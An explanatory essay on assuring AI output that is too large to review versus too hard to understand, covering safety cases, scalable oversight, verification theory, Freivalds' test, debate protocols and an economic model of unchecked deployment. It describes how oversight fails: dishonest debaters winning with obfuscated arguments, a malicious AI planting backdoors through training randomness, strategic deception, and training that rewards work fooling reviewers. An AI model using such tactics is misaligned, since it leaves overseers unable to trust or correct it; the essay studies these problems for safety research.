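# Whether AI output too large to review is as hard to assure as output from a system smarter than its assessors

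## What it means for output to be beyond review

AI systems produce software, research reports and mathematical proofs faster than the people responsible for them can read them. Some of that work is also too hard for those people to judge, even with unlimited time. Writers on AI safety usually discuss both problems under the name scalable oversight, which refers to methods that let people with limited time and skill supervise work they could not check alone, usually with help from other AI systems. It is an open question whether the two problems are equivalent for someone who has to vouch for a system's safety. One difference is that hiring more reviewers adds reading time but doesn't help when the reviewers can't understand the work.

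### Assurance, assessors and safety cases

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety, based on evidence that others can examine, so a developer's private conviction that its model is harmless does not qualify. The assessor is the person or body that must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or a review team within the company.

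The assessor often examines a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The paper also warns of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. An assessor who cannot read all the evidence, or cannot follow it, is clearly at risk of signing such a document.

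Careful review is slow even when the argument is short enough to publish as a paper. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They found no definition of "severe harm" in the safety case and no real evidence for one of its premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. They also had counterexamples to that premise. Software can do damage much faster than this kind of review. In 2012 an erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

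### The two gaps and the equivalence claim

A volume gap exists when assessors could judge any single piece of the output but cannot review all of it. For example, a trained tax inspector can tell whether a given return is in order, but tax offices receive far more returns than their inspectors can open, so they match most of them automatically against employers' records and audit a few.

A competence gap exists when the assessors could not judge the output correctly even with unlimited time. For example, a tone-deaf customer could strike every key on a piano for a week and still not know whether the tuner did the job. The definition assumes that the assessors' skill stays the same, since many people could become experts in almost anything given enough years.

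In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a similar distinction between producers of output. He called a mind of human quality running at very high speed "weakly" superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running very fast would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog thought. Yet he also thought that speed alone could defeat an overseer. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would, given years of its own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that happened to set it free.

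The philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence: faster minds, larger collectives of minds, and minds of higher quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, explains that Bostrom thought these forms are good at different tasks now but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. If he is right, a gap in volume may become a gap in intelligence, because enough ordinary researchers working fast enough might build a system that their assessors cannot understand.

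The equivalence claim is that a volume gap, where there is too much output to review, is as bad for assurance as a competence gap, where the system is smarter than its assessors. In its strong form, the claim is that both gaps leave an assessor equally uninformed, because a page nobody read provides no more evidence than a page nobody understood. In its weak form, the claim is only that both gaps force the assessor to rely on something other than a full review, such as a sample, an automatic test, another AI system's report or the producer's track record.

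The weak form is hard to deny, since it follows almost directly from the definitions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, bears on the strong form. It notes that rules such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. Once volume persistently exceeds their capacity, review becomes nominal. Delegating the judgement to AI brings back the risk of error that review was meant to contain, and delegating it to people uses up the capacity that is in short supply. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting how much material enters review. That would work for the tax office, whose inspectors could do their job properly on fewer returns, but it would not help the piano's owner, who cannot assess even one instrument.

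Random sampling can provide assurance about output that is too large to review in full. Suppose a system produces 100 million pieces of work, and assessors read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no faults. If they judge correctly, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 pieces in 10,000 are faulty (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). Under a competence gap, the same sample gives no such assurance, because the assessors would have passed the faulty pieces too.

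A defender of the strong form can fairly reply that a rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows up to 30,000 faulty pieces among the 100 million. Many safety claims fail if a single piece is bad, and Knight Capital's losses came from one deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable systems, makes a similar concession that a limited amount of expensive checking will probably prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent rare failures. It seems that a volume gap can leave an assessor with a good estimate of the failure rate but almost no knowledge of the rare failures themselves. How far the strong form is true will depend on whether the safety case is about the rate or the rare failures.

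### Three tests

One way to tell the gaps apart is to ask whether adding assessors of the same skill would close them. Ten times as many inspectors can check ten times as many tax returns, but ten tone-deaf customers can judge a piano no better than one can. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) drew nearly this distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of a training method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its output. They classed the mistakes raters make through limited time, attention or care as "tractable", and raters' failures on difficult tasks as "fundamental", because these failures can persist even with perfect information and extended time. They added that the boundary is soft.

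A further test is whether the assessors would judge any single piece correctly if they read it. A survey by Casper and colleagues cites a 2022 experiment in which people with unlimited time to check summaries written by a language model still missed over half of the critical errors. So assessors can lack the skill to judge even a short text from a model that nobody would call superhuman. However, the people in the experiment may not have used the time they had. The survey notes that raters are often paid by the piece, which gives them a reason to cut corners, so some of the missed errors may reflect inattention rather than lack of skill.

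The last test is whether assessors can judge the pieces separately and then combine their verdicts. This mostly works for tax returns but not for a long contract, where an otherwise harmless clause on page 40 may be harmful because of a definition on page 2,100. A 3,000-page contract contains about 4.5 million pairs of pages, and some faults show only when a reader considers three or four pages together. The tests can give different results here. One lawyer with unlimited time might find the fault, which by definition makes the gap one of volume, but 3,000 lawyers with a page each would not. When the work can't be divided, adding people is a poor substitute for giving one person more time, and the volume gap becomes more like a competence gap.

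The problem extends to bodies of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute on handing safety research to AI, lists volume and difficulty as separate dangers. Some arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. A much larger evidence base also leaves more room for complex correlations between results, which are hard to spot. Each result could then pass review on its own while reviewers missed an error common to many of them.

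### How much there is to read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper of June 2026, estimated how large a volume gap could become at a company that automates its own research. The company runs 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent produces about 1,000 tokens a second, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a language model generates at one step. On the other side are 1,000 researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours (2,400 minutes) a week. The daily totals are:

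- Output: 10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens.
- Reading: 1,000 readers × 250 words a minute × 2,400 minutes a week ÷ 7 days ≈ 10^8 words.

If one token counts as one word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read, and the company would need ten million full-time readers to keep up. Lermen then projected the ratio from September 2026 to September 2030, assuming the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. Capacity would double almost seven times in those four years, and the ratio would rise to about a million.

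Several of the assumptions could be badly wrong and the agents would still produce far more than the readers could read. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the total in words is somewhat lower. The speed comes from a report on Nvidia's Blackwell chips running one particular model, and Lermen supposes that whenever an agent waits for a result, another uses its computing power. Both assumptions are generous, but with agents at a tenth of the speed, or a tenth as many agents, output would still be a thousand times what the readers could read. The reading speed of 250 words a minute understates the gap, because checking takes longer than reading. At that speed, the four person-months that went into reviewing DeepMind's safety case would have covered about ten million words.

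The result depends mainly on the assumption that somebody ought to read every token. Lermen's rate is for sustained reasoning, but much of an agent's reasoning is likely to be false starts, restated plans and routine arithmetic, which nobody would read when auditing a human laboratory. DeepMind's plan recommends letting actions of little consequence through, settling obvious cases quickly and saving effort for actions that are both consequential and opaque. It compares this to signals intelligence, where the vast majority of intercepts do not merit much effort. If only one token in 10,000 mattered, Lermen's 1,000 readers would be enough, at least for the reading.

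Something would still have to search all 10,000 tokens to find that one. Lermen makes this point about automated summaries, where the overseer has to compress the activity by a factor of roughly 10,000 before any human sees it. The assessors are then relying on the filter, as the weak form of the equivalence claim predicts. The totals would be the same if all 10,000 agents were mediocre, because the calculation doesn't depend on competence.

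### How the two gaps became one problem

Scalable oversight began as a problem of volume. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which later authors cite for the term, describes the risk that an agent may take too many actions for human oversight to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge. It assumes that people can judge reliably but only occasionally, and looks for ways to train an agent with those few evaluations. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to check for visible dirt as a quick substitute for a person's detailed evaluation of the room. One proposed experiment reveals the reward in only a random 10% of training episodes.

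Later definitions shifted towards the reviewer's competence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives "too fast" and "too complex" as alternative reasons why designers cannot monitor every action. It then argues that human effort is no longer the issue with artificial general intelligence (a system as able as people across most tasks), because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still puts the high cost of frequent human evaluation first among the practical challenges behind scalable oversight. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, and does not mention cost.

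The examples stayed the same when the definitions changed. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk by a researcher then at OpenAI, started from a premise about competence: as AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike gave the example of a language model that writes all of a program's source code. People would struggle to evaluate the code reliably because it might contain many subtle bugs, and programmers already miss bugs in code that people write. Leike proposed using a second model to point out possible bugs, on the principle, which others dispute, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike called writing the code a "level two" task, one that people can evaluate reliably only with an assistant whose own training tasks they could evaluate unaided.

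The codebase gives mixed results on the three tests. More reviewers would cover more files. A competent programmer could judge most individual functions, though the subtle bugs that Leike had in mind would get past some reviewers. Judging each file separately is not enough to judge the program, because many bugs arise from how the parts work together. Discussion during the talk also raised the problem that proving a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which may then require another assistant to judge. This problem could arise even in quite a short program.

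Other work also uses very long output to illustrate superhuman AI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) asks how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves, and gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The code's length suggests a volume gap, and its complexity suggests a competence gap. DeepMind's plan discusses an AI system that is assumed to be superhuman, and its example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. The stated problem is that expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the contract. If a second AI system pointed out a flaw in a few lines, a person could quickly judge whether it was real, as one would expect with a volume gap.

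This habit may exist partly because output too long to read is easy to picture, while output that nobody can judge is very hard to give an example of, since whoever gives one has to know what is wrong with it. Leike met the same obstacle in designing experiments, which need tasks too difficult for people to evaluate directly and yet some way of knowing the right answer. People probably also merged the two problems because they share a remedy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single sentence to name both agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that operate outside the reviewer's expertise. It then offers one set of methods for both, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

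*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes both the volume of output and the difficulty of understanding it in a single measure, the "oversight gap". This is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A larger volume of experiments, code and decisions widens the gap by raising the need for oversight. Results that are harder for people to understand widen it by lowering the capacity to oversee, which includes both expertise and resources such as labour and monitoring tools. Of two companies with equally large gaps, one could therefore need more reviewers while the other needs reviewers with more expertise.

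## Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike's proposal to have a second model review AI-written code relied on the principle that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), holds a similar view. If they are right, assessors short of time could review more than they could write, and assessors short of skill could judge work somewhat better than their own. John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks the principle looks true mainly because people choose to delegate work that is easy to check.

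### The everyday evidence

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that checking work is easier than doing it, mostly with examples from ordinary life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging their employees than the employees spend working, and Leike argues that if these judgments didn't work at all, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

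Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the organisers sent the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Although two committees can like the same mistaken paper, the above-chance agreement shows that 12 hours of reviewing produced some information about 1,000 hours of work.

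In *Note on something from the superalignment section*, Aaron Scher distinguishes the claim that evaluating alignment research is at least slightly easier than doing it from the claim that the advantage is large enough to matter for automating the research. Scher doubts that being able to tell bad papers from the rest is enough.

Leike also listed exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than doing. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. If reviewers suspect that code contains a trojan, they can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. These exceptions are a problem for assurance because assessors most need the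 principle to hold when the system might be working against them.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that people could still read and understand what the models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once people couldn't. Leike also reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear right answer, although the team had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025.

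### Problems that are easy to check by definition

Leike's formal evidence came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit its exams into ten sessions without giving any pupil two exams at once. If it can, a timetable proves it, and a clerk can check that timetable pupil by pupil. Finding the timetable may be much harder, because there are 10^100 ways to put 100 exams into ten sessions.

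NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems like this one, where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly.

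Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argued that using NP as evidence that answers are usually easy to check is close to circular, because a problem belongs to NP only if its answers are easy to check. His counterexample from outside NP was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing such a program is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. An assessor can run a program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, it might still stop later.

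Christiano replied in the comments that Wentworth was comparing making an easy example with judging a borderline one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophical work on what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. It is easy to see, for example, that a program with no loops or recursion always halts.

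Another commenter turned this into a rule. The producer has to supply a proof with the program, and the customer rejects any proof that is too hard to check. The rule also deals with some other counterexamples. One reader pointed out that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy. Safety cases likewise put the burden of proof on the developer.

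Checking can be easier than doing even for problems outside NP. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato showed that finding true statements about a program is harder, in a formal sense, than checking a statement that is already given, although no method can do either for every program.

The rule of sending work back protects customers only when they notice they are unsure. Wentworth replied to Christiano that the real difficulty is an adversary, who would look for cases that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. For example, he argued that checking whether software is secure is harder than writing secure software. In a later discussion, a reader suggested that this is partly because authors can stick to techniques they understand, while reviewers must handle whatever they receive. Wentworth also thought that reviewing papers is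 easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one error carried a death sentence.

Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either. In his view, delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone else has found, and other AI systems could find them. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone points them out. In some entries he had looked at from a contest for deceptive programs, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, since people would usually fail to notice such flaws even if there were many.

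A meaningful chance of catching fraud may be enough to get useful work out of an AI system, but a safety case usually needs more. As another commenter pointed out, confirming and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. The claim that some input makes a program leak passwords is like a problem in NP, because such an input proves the claim. The claim that no input makes it leak passwords may have no short proof, just as there is generally no known short proof that a school's exams won't fit into ten sessions.

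A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that training AI to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. The reviewers' mistakes are then no longer random, because training favours work that exploits those mistakes.

### The properties that a check leaves out

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to a single belief. He guessed that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a buyer can easily see that a chair holds a person's weight. But the chair, desk and screen may together put the neck at an awkward angle, and the soreness comes much later, when its cause is no longer obvious.

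He concluded that the easily checked properties of a product rarely include everything that matters about it. His examples of hard-to-check properties in an AI system were whether it is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations as people's does. He argued that people can't safely delegate the job of making such a system safe if their survival depends on even one property they can't check.

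Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that programs have certain properties, solve only part of this problem. Wentworth imagined outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large chunk of code. A verification tool could prove that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. But he expected writing the specification to take at least as much work as writing the code, and he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to write it down. He also expected a security expert to distrust the tool's assumptions.

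How serious this is for a volume gap depends on the program. The specification of a sorting program fits in one sentence (the output has the same items as the input, in sorted order), however long the program is. A payroll system's specification has to include the tax rules. If the specification is as long as the code, it is also too long for the assessor to review.

Some commenters thought that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano. One said that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy and considers it hard, for instance, to verify whether someone is good at their job. This commenter also accused Wentworth of jumping from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth denied this and repeated that a single necessary property that is hard to check is enough. Another commenter said that "verification is easier than generation"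 is a comparison and doesn't imply that verification is easy. On this reading, a refrigerator's hidden faults count against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

The claim that checking is easier than doing seems the more defensible one, but it helps an assessor less. If a piece of work takes a century to do and ten years to check, checking is much easier than doing but still too slow to be useful. Wentworth's point about missing properties also holds regardless of what Christiano believes.

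### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of this dispute is about work that a person has to read and judge. When the claim is precise, a computer can sometimes check a huge output with much less computation than it took to produce, even if the producer is dishonest. One example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1979.

A matrix is a table of numbers. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, so does their product AB, and the textbook method uses n multiplications for each of its n² entries. For n = 1,000, that makes 1,000³ = 10^9 multiplications. Suppose an untrusted system supplies a table C and claims that it equals AB. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, a set of lecture slides, gives a way to test the claim without computing AB:

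1. Choose a random column r of n zeros and ones, by flipping a coin for each.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two final columns are the same.

Each check multiplies a table by a column three times, at n² multiplications each time, for a total of 3 × 10^6. The columns always match if C is right. If C is wrong, they match with probability at most 1/2, a theorem that also appears in lecture notes from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (UIUC, 2019).

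To see why, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test accepts C only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. Suppose every coin flip except the j-th has already happened. Changing the j-th number in r from 0 to 1 changes the total for row i by that entry, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. A wrong table therefore fails the test at least half the time.

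A wrong table passes 20 independent checks with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. The 20 checks take 6 × 10^7 multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. The difference grows with the size of the table. For n = 1,000,000, recomputing takes 10^18 multiplications and 20 checks take 6 × 10^13, nearly 17,000 times fewer.

Freivalds' test is also good at catching rare errors, which ordinary sampling tends to miss. Suppose exactly one of the million entries in C is wrong. An assessor who recomputes 10,000 random entries uses 10^7 multiplications and has a 1% chance of finding the error. Three of Freivalds' checks use slightly fewer multiplications and find it with probability 7/8. They do better because each random column combines the entries instead of testing them separately, so an error anywhere can change the result. The system must commit to C before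 it has access to the coin flips, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

### Proofs that a checker can question or sample

An interactive proof lets the checker ask the producer questions that depend on random choices. For example, suppose a colour-blind woman has two socks that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the socks are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

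The woman could never judge the claim by looking at the socks, however long she had, so this is a competence gap. She can still become almost certain that the friend is right. The tone-deaf piano owner could use the same method to establish that two keys sound different to the tuner, but that wouldn't show that the piano was in tune, which is what the owner wanted to know.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a fast checker can use interactive proofs to confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. It contains all of NP and probably much more. The producer may need vast computing power to answer the checker's questions.

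A probabilistically checkable proof further reduces how much the checker has to read. An ordinary proof may have a mistake in only one line, which someone reading random lines would probably miss. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that a proof of any NP statement can be rewritten in a longer, redundant form that avoids this problem. In each check, the checker reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the checker rejects the supposed proof at least half the time, whatever the proof contains.

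These results depend on conditions that would be hard to meet in a safety case. The statement and the rules of proof have to be formal, and the producer has to do the extra work of rewriting the proof and commit to the text before learning which bits the checker will read. In the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 post, the PCP theorem is cited as a sign that a very large class of problems is easy to verify. The discussion also includes the objection that the obstacle is people having no idea how to verify the solutions they care about, rather than a shortage of computing power.

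### Debate as a way of checking

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to bring some of this power to questions that need human judgement. One AI system defends an answer by breaking it into simpler claims. Its opponent picks a claim to dispute, the first system breaks that claim into simpler ones, and this repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. If each claim divides into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument ends in a million small claims, but the judge has to check only one.

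*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewing system disputes a step that calls a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can quickly check which version is in use without having read the rest of the code.

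Debate should work because a false conclusion must depend on at least one false claim or bad inference. An honest opponent challenges that step, then challenges the faulty step in the argument given for it, and continues until the debate reaches a mistake that the judge can see. The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, a fast judge could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano on their own work with the method, extended the result to a larger class by letting each debater question copies of the other about earlier statements.

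Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano never expected this of real systems. They hoped a capable system would have good enough shortcuts to find its way through a huge argument. But when they tested debate with people, they found a way for a dishonest debater to win.

### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

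In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. The argument is very large and only a few of its steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can show that it does with a standard test for primes, which proves that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater chooses some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, in roughly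 a thousand steps, and in 2020 nobody could factor RSA-2048.

They didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, because it seemed possible to build obfuscated arguments for all of them. In their general recipe, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and would support the answer if it were true. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way and keeps going. If the answer is wrong, some of the sub-claims are almost certainly false, but the debater who made them doesn't know which.

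The judge can't just reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because correct arguments can look the same. A dishonest critic can claim that a correct argument has a mistake somewhere but that they can't find it. Whether or not there is a flaw, the judge sees a complicated argument, two conflicting estimates of how likely it is to contain one, and a sample of steps that all seem fine.

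Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish, in effect, only what they could establish by writing out the whole argument and having a machine check it. Debate may still help with arguments too large for an unaided person, but only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't invalidate it. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert with long experience may be rightly 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step.

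Obfuscated arguments are a problem for plans to build safety cases on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names them as the main way one of its central claims could fail. The claim is that debate between real systems gives approximately the same answers as an idealised procedure would. Expanding the whole debate would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but nobody has the computing power to do that.

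### Two attempts at a solution

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It drops the recursion and requires the debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, but the argument can become very long. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a short computation by an AI system can become far too long to write out once every step has to make sense to a person. For instance, if the length grew with the square of the number of steps, a computation of a million steps would become an argument of a trillion steps.

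Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings back the recursion but changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her sub-claims. Alice can't reliably identify a wrong probability, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

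The paper proves that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win, whatever the estimator does. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The second result removes the advantage that obfuscation gave to the dishonest side.

A suitable argument has to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps that all have to be right is about 90% likely to be right if each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but only 37% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. A judge's estimates are never precise enough to tell these two cases apart, so the protocol rejects such an argument even when it is correct. The prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but there may be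 true claims for which it can't find one. In the programming example, Alice could make her case more stable by supplying many tests, so that her conclusion didn't depend on any single test.

The July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem by correcting the definition of stability. The definition had used conditional probabilities (the chance that one sub-claim is true given others) instead of the probability of each sub-claim by itself.

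Other conditions also limit what an assessor could conclude. The main results cover questions for which a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that could be checked with the help of human judgements. They also assume that training brings both systems close to their best strategies, which real training may not do. The goal is for the prover to correctly answer almost all questions in a given range. That kind of guarantee could support a safety case about the rate of failure, but a safety case about a single catastrophic mistake would need a stronger one.

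### When volume makes work opaque

An obfuscated argument is formally a volume gap, because a person could judge each step and would find the flaw after reading enough of them. In practice, it has most of the disadvantages of a competence gap. Checking a sample of the steps is little use, because almost every step is right. A more capable assistant may not help much either, since even the system that wrote the argument can't find the flaw. The strong form of the equivalence claim seems close to true for long arguments in which every step has to hold and nobody can test the conclusion directly.

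Size alone doesn't make output hard to assure. A matrix product with a trillion entries is far too large to read, but a computer can settle whether it is correct with 20 checks, which would work equally well if the producer were much smarter than the assessor. Assessors can check output too large to read when the claim is precise and breaks down into parts so that an error anywhere is likely to show up in a check that takes little computation. Freivalds' test and the PCP theorem meet the last condition through mathematics, while debate depends on an opponent who can find the error or at least estimate where errors are likely.

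Much of what AI systems produce mixes precise claims with judgement. A comment on Leike's 2026 essay points out that a model writing research code makes dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that nobody can isolate these and check them individually. A computer could confirm every calculation in the resulting report, but the assessor would still be relying on the model's judgement of which results to include.

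## The cost of checking as the dividing line

Freivalds' test and obfuscated arguments both suggest that assurance depends more on how much work a check takes than on the amount of output or the intelligence of its producer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic model around the cost of checking. They argue that once AI can do most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can afford to verify.

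### Four zones

The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. t ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because a good expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them, but experienced people also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, verification by the first costs 50% more.

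A firm automates a task if an AI agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It verifies the result if checking costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay to have the task checked. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The last column of the table gives made-up shares for an economy in which agents can cheaply do 80% of tasks, people can affordably verify 50%, and 40% of tasks meet both conditions.

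| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 10% |

Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what agents can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify. In this example it is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points. They point out that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone, which can be larger than the gap, as it is here. If computing became cheap enough for agents to do every task, and verification stayed the same, the runaway risk zone would grow to 50%.

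### Why firms would use work they haven't checked

Suppose an agent's report is worth $1,000 to a firm and would cost $1,500 to check. An unchecked report does $2,000 of harm on average, $200 to the firm and $1,800 to other people. The firm gains $800 by using the report unchecked, loses $500 by checking it first, and gains nothing by not using it. So it will use the report unchecked, even though doing so causes $1,000 more harm than good overall.

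This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment "privately rational". They add that the harm may stay hidden for some time, because the work meets the targets the firm measures but isn't what people wanted. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such harm, and a limit on how much agent work a firm may use. In their model, harmful output is the total amount of agent work multiplied by the share that departs from people's intentions and by the share that nobody verifies. If 10% of the work is misaligned and half is unverified, 5% of the total is harmful and undetected. A firm that halved its unverified share could use twice as much agent work within the same limit.

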